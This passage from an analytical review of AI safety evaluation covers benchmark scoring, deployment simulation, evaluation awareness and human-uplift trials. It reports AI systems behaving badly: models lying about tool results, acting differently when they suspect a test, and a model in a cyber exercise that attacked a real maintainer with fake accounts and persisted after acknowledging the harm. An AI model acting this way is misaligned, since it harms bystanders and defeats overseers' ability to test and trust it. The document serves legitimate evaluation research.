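F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini labeled 97% of the safe records as safe but beat the program by only 0.012, because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

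The choice of score also changes how closely R-Judge tracks capability. F1 and the share of safe records correctly cleared are calculated from the same verdicts, but F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, the general knowledge test, and the other score had a correlation of only 0.16. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a benchmark measures capability without specifying the score.

Agent-safety benchmarks also rank models differently. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on four such benchmarks and found no evidence of agreement (Kendall's W = 0.10, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect; p = 0.94), but 12 models are too few to show that agreement is absent. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, R-Judge and AgentHarm (which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks) at first seemed to rank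 models in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18.

Wang and colleagues did find one strong relationship, between AgentHarm and a separate test that used jailbreaks to make forbidden requests. To control for capability, they removed the part of each ranking that they could predict from two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and correlated what was left. The correlation across 19 models was 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. The equivalent correlations were −0.11 for the share of safe records that models cleared in R-Judge and 0.21 for InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the data they read.

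This suggests that AgentHarm and the jailbreak test share something beyond the knowledge those two exams measure. Wang and colleagues call it harmful compliance, not general safety. The tasks in AgentHarm and the jailbreak test overlap heavily, and OpenAI language models graded both.

AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks skill. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that judged only 4% of R-Judge's safe records to be safe, had the highest AgentHarm score of the 18 models in the main comparison. Controlling for MMLU and GPQA doesn't fully solve this problem, because neither tests skill with tools. Two other models had no usable AgentHarm results. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would still have been positive, at 0.46, but its interval would have included zero.

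### Can a composite do without a common property?

A score can be useful without measuring a single property. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition, including heart rate and muscle tone. Doctors can use the total even if the signs don't rise and fall together. Stewart and colleagues likewise accept that a composite score can rank models on overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes.

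A composite score can be used without inferring that a single property explains the results, but someone must justify its weights. With equal weights, model A from the start of this section has 40 failures and model B has 50. If a buyer considers a weapons failure three times as serious as a fraud failure, A has 100 points against it and B has 70. The buyer can sensibly choose B without believing that one property explains both kinds of refusal.

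Few safety averages use weights chosen in this way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a plain average gives extra weight to any behaviour that several similar benchmarks test. Saturation shifts the weights further. An average model could gain at most about eight points on each of HELM Safety's three saturated datasets. It could gain 12.5 points on HarmBench just by refusing 50 more requests for copyrighted text, though most readers of a safety leaderboard probably don't have copyright in mind.

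Making a composite score more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more useful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench, then checked how well 25 items could reproduce the resulting ranking. The correlation was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench so that stricter models scored higher on all three benchmarks. But the reversed score also goes up when a model refuses harmless requests. The less consistent average, or two separate scores, would be more useful to a buyer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

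A composite score also can't support predictions about harms it leaves out. Model A's total for fraud and weapons gives no reason to expect it to handle questions about self-harm well, unless there is evidence that a common property affects how it handles all three. A buyer comparing two chatbots on known dangers can still use a well-weighted total, provided that a good result on one danger doesn't hide an unacceptable result on another.

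## Does a test score predict how often a model misbehaves in use?

The extrapolation inference has two steps, first from a model's behavior in a test to its behavior with real users, and then from that behavior to injury or loss. The first step is easier to check, because a developer can sample real conversations after a release and compare the model's behavior in them with its test results.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison for several models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The table gives some of their results for GPT-5.4. The test, "Challenging Prompts", is a set of difficult requests that OpenAI uses in its system cards.

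| Unsafe content | Unsafe rate on Challenging Prompts | Rate in real ChatGPT conversations, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

Read as rates in use, the test scores would overestimate harassment by a factor of about 330 and graphic violence by about 1,200. Dividing every score by the same number wouldn't correct this. GPT-5.4 failed two and a half times as often on the violence prompts as on the sexual ones, but in real conversations it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as graphic violence. It also produced two kinds of unsafe content in use that it never produced in the test.

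### Unusual prompts and recognisable tests

Part of the gap comes from how testers choose prompts. A random sample of ordinary messages would produce very few failures, so testers look for messages that are likely to cause them. Challenging Prompts consists of real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. As with AILuminate, the score doesn't measure how often users send such messages.

A test can also leave out a kind of misbehaviour altogether. After releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI discovered that the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". Test designers probably wouldn't have thought to check for it in advance.

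The other obstacle is evaluation awareness. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 2% of the prompts it recognises as tests and 8% of the others. If it recognises half of the test prompts, it will score 5%. If it mistakes only one in 20 similar requests from users for a test, it will respond unsafely to 7.7% of them.

A test can also overstate how dangerous a model is. A model that treats the people in a scenario as fictional may do things to them that it wouldn't do to real people.

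### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method for getting round both obstacles is called deployment simulation. It starts with a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. For each message, OpenAI deletes the current model's reply and everything after it, then has the new model reply instead. If a user asked GPT-5.2 to draft a cover letter and then to add a qualification they don't have, GPT-5.4 would receive the whole exchange up to and including the second request, and reply to that request.

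An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't already tracking. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and finalise the judge's instructions for each category. The judge then labels the replies, and the share it assigns to each category is the forecast. After the release, the same judge labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the rate in each category with the forecast.

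Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and the other nine covered mostly dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, where the rates may differ.

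These are six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. Only the first three got the direction of the change right.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
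| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### Did it predict which problems would get worse?

A developer deciding on a release may care most about large changes, so Williams and colleagues looked at cases in which a category's real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between consecutive releases. In the 13 cases that had Challenging Prompts results, the simulation predicted the right direction 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts did so seven times (54%), which is close to chance.

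Three of the six failures for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. Every model had scored 0% on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. If small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation did better in both comparisons, but only by a few cases. It also correctly predicted 84% of large changes across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover.

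OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of exact rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

Some categories of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so any method that reflects this will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a prediction that assumes GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

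OpenAI had preregistered a prediction that the simulation would be more accurate than this assumption, but the results didn't support it. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was no lower (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine.

That split makes the simulation look better than it is. Williams and colleagues defined the first group as the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so an assumption of no change must be wrong by at least that much. Before a release, nobody knows which categories will belong to that group. A developer who trusted the simulation only when it predicted a large change would have acted on its forecast for calculator hacking, which was its least accurate.

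The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become about six times rarer, but it became about three times more common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the replay software. The software was the main cause of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

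OpenAI suspects the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. If OpenAI is right, future forecasts should be much better, but they will need to be tested against new releases.

### How much do these comparisons prove?

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. OpenAI registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before releasing the model. It then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

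The simulation predicted exact rates more accurately than estimates based on Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't present this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. Those estimates were also at a disadvantage because the researchers converted test scores into rates in use by fitting a line for each category to results from only three earlier models.

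The same judge labelled the simulated and the real replies, so a match between the two rates shows that the simulation predicted the judge's verdicts, but not that those verdicts were correct. As with very safe models on a benchmark, false alarms could outnumber the real cases. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, that would add 10 cases per 100,000, more than the measured rates for extremism or self-harm.

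A model's rate of misbehavior also changes while it is in use. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between one model and the next. Changes in users' requests and in OpenAI's instructions to the model may explain some of this. A forecast based on last month's conversations can't account for a new feature or a news event that changes what people ask. A replay also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how users would respond to the new model, including how someone trying to get around its refusals would adapt.

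Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. An unreleased coding agent could delete a real file during the replay, so Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the results of the agent's actions. When this simulator had no extra information, a GPT-5.4-based judge shown a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could use the original conversation, a copy of the code, a database of past results and read-only network services. This suggests that realistic replays of coding agents are possible, at least for a company with access to that material.

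### What can outsiders learn from public conversations?

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On average, their forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is a weak basis for choosing between two models, but the forecasts are good enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

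In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) looked at where the forecasts went wrong. Errors were much larger for the six categories most closely connected to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. By one measure, they were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat contains mostly short exchanges with models that had few tools, so it gives a new model little opportunity to misuse tools.

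Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average forecast error for dishonesty and similar categories only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations using 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned behavior. They compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misconduct, such as deception or resistance to oversight. For the 11 models in both sets, the correlation between the rankings was 0.97.

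This could mean that everyday conversations reveal a general tendency that also governs serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll also raise the possibility that ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, determine much of the Petri ranking too. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Until someone can, a good rank on WildChat is evidence about common failures but little evidence about serious ones.

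### Do models recognise tests?

Models can often tell a test from real use when asked. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, summarise the result as performance well above chance. This is evidence that models can recognise tests, but it doesn't show that they behave differently in them.

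Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They showed each transcript to a separate copy of the model and asked whether the transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how someone might be checking or grading its work.

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
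|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning mentions checking or grading | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

Replayed conversations resembled real ones much more closely than conventional tests did. The separate copy classified 5.1% of them as tests, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. Conventional tests often had simple giveaways, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

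The figure of nearly 100% may not apply to refusal benchmarks. The conventional tests in this comparison covered scheming, cheating on tasks, coding, mathematics and other technical questions, and none was a plain list of harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues' results for the open model Qwen3.5-27B suggest that models may be less likely to recognize such lists as tests. The possibility of being evaluated came up in the model's reasoning for 14.0% of HarmBench prompts and 7.5% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 9.5% of WildChat messages.

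Those percentages count only what the model wrote down. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a falling rate of mentions can be misleading. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Donnelly and colleagues also tried to detect unspoken awareness from a model's internal activity. They trained a Qwen model to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, but none of the three families of methods they tried reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

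### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A test score may understate how often a model misbehaves in use if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment on this from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content while leaving the task unchanged. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This is what one would expect if the model had been behaving well partly because it suspected a test, though suppressing the features may have affected it in other ways.

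Awareness of being tested can make a model either less or more likely to comply with a harmful request. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes cases in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to change how aware it was of being tested. In one case, making the model less aware turned a refusal into compliance. In another, making it more aware also led it to comply, presumably because a harmful request seems harmless if it is only a test.

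There is mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test, according to the review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). It reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about being tested into the reasoning of open models, with limited effect on the models' answers. However, an inserted statement may matter less than a suspicion the model already has. The review also cites a study in which training models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer, even though they never mentioned being tested.

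*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Montoya, Haskins and Adams) demonstrated this kind of silent effect with models trained to write code differently in tests. After the researchers removed every detectable mention of testing from their main model's reasoning, its behaviour still differed by 7.0 percentage points between test-like and real-looking tasks. In a smaller model, the difference was 65.3 points. Because the researchers had trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that such a difference can persist without any mention of a test, but not how common it is.

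Part of the disagreement may come from treating evaluation awareness as a single ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that the measures were barely correlated. A model that is good at identifying tests may not act on that knowledge. A developer therefore can't use the share of tests a model recognises to correct an unsafe rate, because the size and even the direction of the correction depend on the model and the task.

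*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

### An attack on a real person during a test

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. It called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

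If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought nobody involved was real, the incident would be weak evidence of how it treats people it knows are real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (UK AISI, October 2026) by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.

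With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore had a large effect, but the researchers detected no effect from evidence that a real person would suffer.

The researchers also stopped the task and asked the model about the situation. With about four of the additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it attacked anyway when it returned to the task. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in circumstances where they had said an attack would cause harm. This gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question, and was clear for only three models when the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real.

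This is a problem for benchmarks that use a model's answers to questions to predict what it will do as an agent. Mythos 5 would have passed a test on whether the attack was acceptable.

The replay was itself a simulation, and Mythos 5 may have doubted the summary. But a model that wrongly believes nothing is real can also cause harm outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation. They recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model says the situation is fake.

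Good behavior in a test is harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, and Opus 5.5 in none. Newer Claude models seem to have improved, but their reasoning also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement would remain if the models didn't suspect a test.

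GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of test runs, but in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed they were real, so 32% is a poor estimate of how often it would attack real people. Its attacks are still a reason for concern because they were outside the limits it had been given.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

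Even a perfectly realistic replay can miss a rare failure. If a failure has a probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A developer who replays 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰). If the chatbot then had 100 million conversations with the public, the failure would occur about ten times.

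A replay of 10 million conversations would raise the chance of the failure appearing at least once to about 63%, and a replay of about 30 million would raise it to 95%, in line with the rule of three for tests without failures. The judge would also have to notice the failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe conversation in 10,000, a replay of 1 million would produce about 100 false alarms, and someone would have to read them all for a 10% chance of finding a real failure.

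OpenAI says that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Its search for new kinds of misbehaviour was less sensitive. Williams and colleagues found no new kinds in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but they had designed the search to catch only problems that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The result therefore rules out only new problems more common than about one in 35,000 conversations, and only if the automated audit detects anything that appears ten times.

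A developer can find rare failures with fewer replays by testing the conversations where they are most likely. Suppose the catastrophic failure happens only in conversations about one subject, which make up one in 1,000 of the total, and occurs in one in 10,000 of those. The overall rate is still one in 10 million, but replaying 30,000 conversations on that subject would have a 95% chance of revealing the failure. The developer could then estimate the overall rate by dividing the observed rate by 1,000. The developer would still need about 30 million conversations to find 30,000 on that subject, unless it wrote some itself or generated several replies to each.

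How often a model is found to misbehave can depend heavily on which transcripts are searched. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, including training runs and other tests, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

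All four happened in tests from the same supplier, where a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A random sample of one million of the 481 million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Anthropic could narrow its first search because it already suspected that internet access during cyber tests was a problem. When a new model can do things that its predecessors couldn't, the developer may not know which conversations to replay, and the old conversations may not contain any request that would trigger the failure.

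## Do test results predict what happens when people use a model?

Even if the hypothetical developer could predict its chatbot's replies perfectly, it wouldn't know what people would do with them. The second step of the extrapolation inference, from a model's behaviour to injury or loss, therefore requires evidence about people as well as models.

### Uplift needs a comparison group

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise use. To measure it, researchers usually assign people at random to work with or without the model, set both groups the same task and compare the results:

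uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Many studies report the ratio of the two rates instead. Suppose 12 of 100 people complete a dangerous task with a chatbot's help. If 10 people in another group of 100 do so with only the internet, the uplift is 2 percentage points, or a factor of 1.2. If one person does, the uplift is 11 points, or a factor of 12. The chatbot might have given identical replies in both cases, so the developer couldn't tell the two cases apart by reading the conversations. Uplift can also be negative if a model misleads people or keeps them away from a better source.

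Researchers have to assign access to the model at random, because people who choose to use a chatbot may be more skilled or more determined than people who don't.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. Comparing people who use a model with people who have none measures the model's total effect, but a developer that already offers an older model may want to know what the new one adds. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave participants eight hours to make a program run faster using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without a model, so it can't show how much either model helped in total.

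A control group "without AI" is also becoming harder to define. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. AI tools are now part of everyday work, so it is difficult to decide what a control group should have and to keep the group from using AI. Models can also change during a study. The studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, enough to detect a large effect but often too few to detect a modest one.

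### Chatbots and medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people work out what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a patient at home and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice.

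Three groups each consulted one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in under 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with chatbots, but its odds of naming a relevant condition (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times theirs, with a 95% interval of 1.45 to 2.13. That implies the control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of cases.

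Using the models therefore made almost no difference to how well people decided what to do, and made them worse at recognising what might be wrong. Someone who had seen only the models' 94.9% score would probably have expected a large improvement.

Participants in the trial described symptoms they had read about rather than their own. Real patients might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly.

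### Where the right answers went missing

The conversations show that relevant conditions disappeared at two points. The table gives the share of cases where at least one relevant condition appeared.

| Model | Model alone, given the full scenario | Model in conversation with a person | Person's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
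| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

The first loss happened partly because the models no longer had the full scenario, only what people chose to tell them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the first message left out information the model needed. The person supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those.

The second loss happened between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at picking out the right suggestions than chance.

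The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

A benchmark that supplies the whole scenario and scores the model's answer can't detect either loss. It wouldn't raise a model's score for asking about missing symptoms or making clear which of its suggestions was most likely, although both would probably have helped these participants more than extra medical knowledge.

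### Exams, simulated patients and bias tests

A trial with 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so a cheaper test that could predict its results would be useful. Bean and colleagues tried two. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with the success of the people who had used that model.

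Models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded in the matching scenario. The comparison covers only 30 combinations of model and scenario, and one condition had just six exam questions, so it could have missed a weak relationship, but probably not one strong enough to justify relying on the exam.

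The second test replaced the people with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge and talked to each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, doing better than real people on both. They also behaved far more uniformly, choosing the right action either all ten times or never in 26 of the 30 combinations.

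The simulation was too optimistic, and it only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. In scenarios where the simulated patients' success rate at choosing an action was 10 points higher, real people's success rate was only about 2 to 3 points higher. The two groups' success rates at naming conditions were unrelated. Researchers who test chatbots on simulated users therefore need to check the simulation against real users before they treat its results as a forecast.

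Bias researchers had met a similar problem earlier. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared "trick tests" with realistic writing tasks. One trick test gives a model a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients" and asks who "she" is. For the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers and exercises for English learners, all about characters in various occupations. The researchers applied the same three measures of gender bias to both kinds of test.

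Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three trick tests, but in only two of the nine realistic comparisons. Picking a model at random would identify the least biased one in three of the nine on average. The four other models, from Google's PaLM family, showed a similar pattern. Results also differed from one realistic task to another, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still write stereotyped customer profiles.

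Lum and colleagues tested only seven models, all now obsolete, so their study doesn't measure current benchmarks. They also examined only the text the models produced. They argue that stereotyped stories could affect which jobs children think are open to them, but they didn't study any children.

### Biology questions on a computer

The concern in the medical trial was that people might do worse with a model, but for dangerous knowledge it is that they might do better. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured whether people did better with a model on work that can be done at a computer. They used eight sets of questions and tasks relevant to biosecurity, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

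Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between having models and having only the internet, so each person's answers with and without models could be compared. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4.

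Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the ratio of the success rates. Novices without models got about 5% of answers right, or odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 22 to 100, a success rate of 18%. Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as likely to be right as those without, which is still a large uplift.

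On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices' average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7% with AI. Experts working without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. As in the medical trial, models working alone often did better than novices who used them. But here the novices still gained a great deal, perhaps because they had much more time and could consult several models, and because internet searches helped little with such hard questions.

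The size of the uplift also depended on what the control group had. On one long task, all participants received the scientific paper containing the key method. Those without models scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%, which is no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect the paper had already given people most of the help a model could offer. This result is less certain than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

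Benchmark scores predicted the outcome better in this study than in the medical trial, but the outcome was easier to predict because it was the accuracy of novices' answers to benchmark questions. The study shows that novices can get much of a model's knowledge into a written answer, but it doesn't show that they can carry out the work. The results on the written questions also come from only ten people.

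### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of practical work. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together resemble a procedure for making a virus. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions during the summer of 2025.

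The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

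The benchmarks had led people to expect a different result. The models available to participants included o3, which had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an article by a co-author of the trial. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also predicted that the group with models would do clearly better.

### Why nine successes leave the question open

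The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have given that group the higher rate.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks turned out to be much harder than that, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

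A standard formula gives the number of people that each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% level of significance:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as the trial had. Detecting a 1.4-fold increase would take more than 1,600 per group.

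Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, so that the results of each task informed the estimates for the others. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model's assumptions are right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

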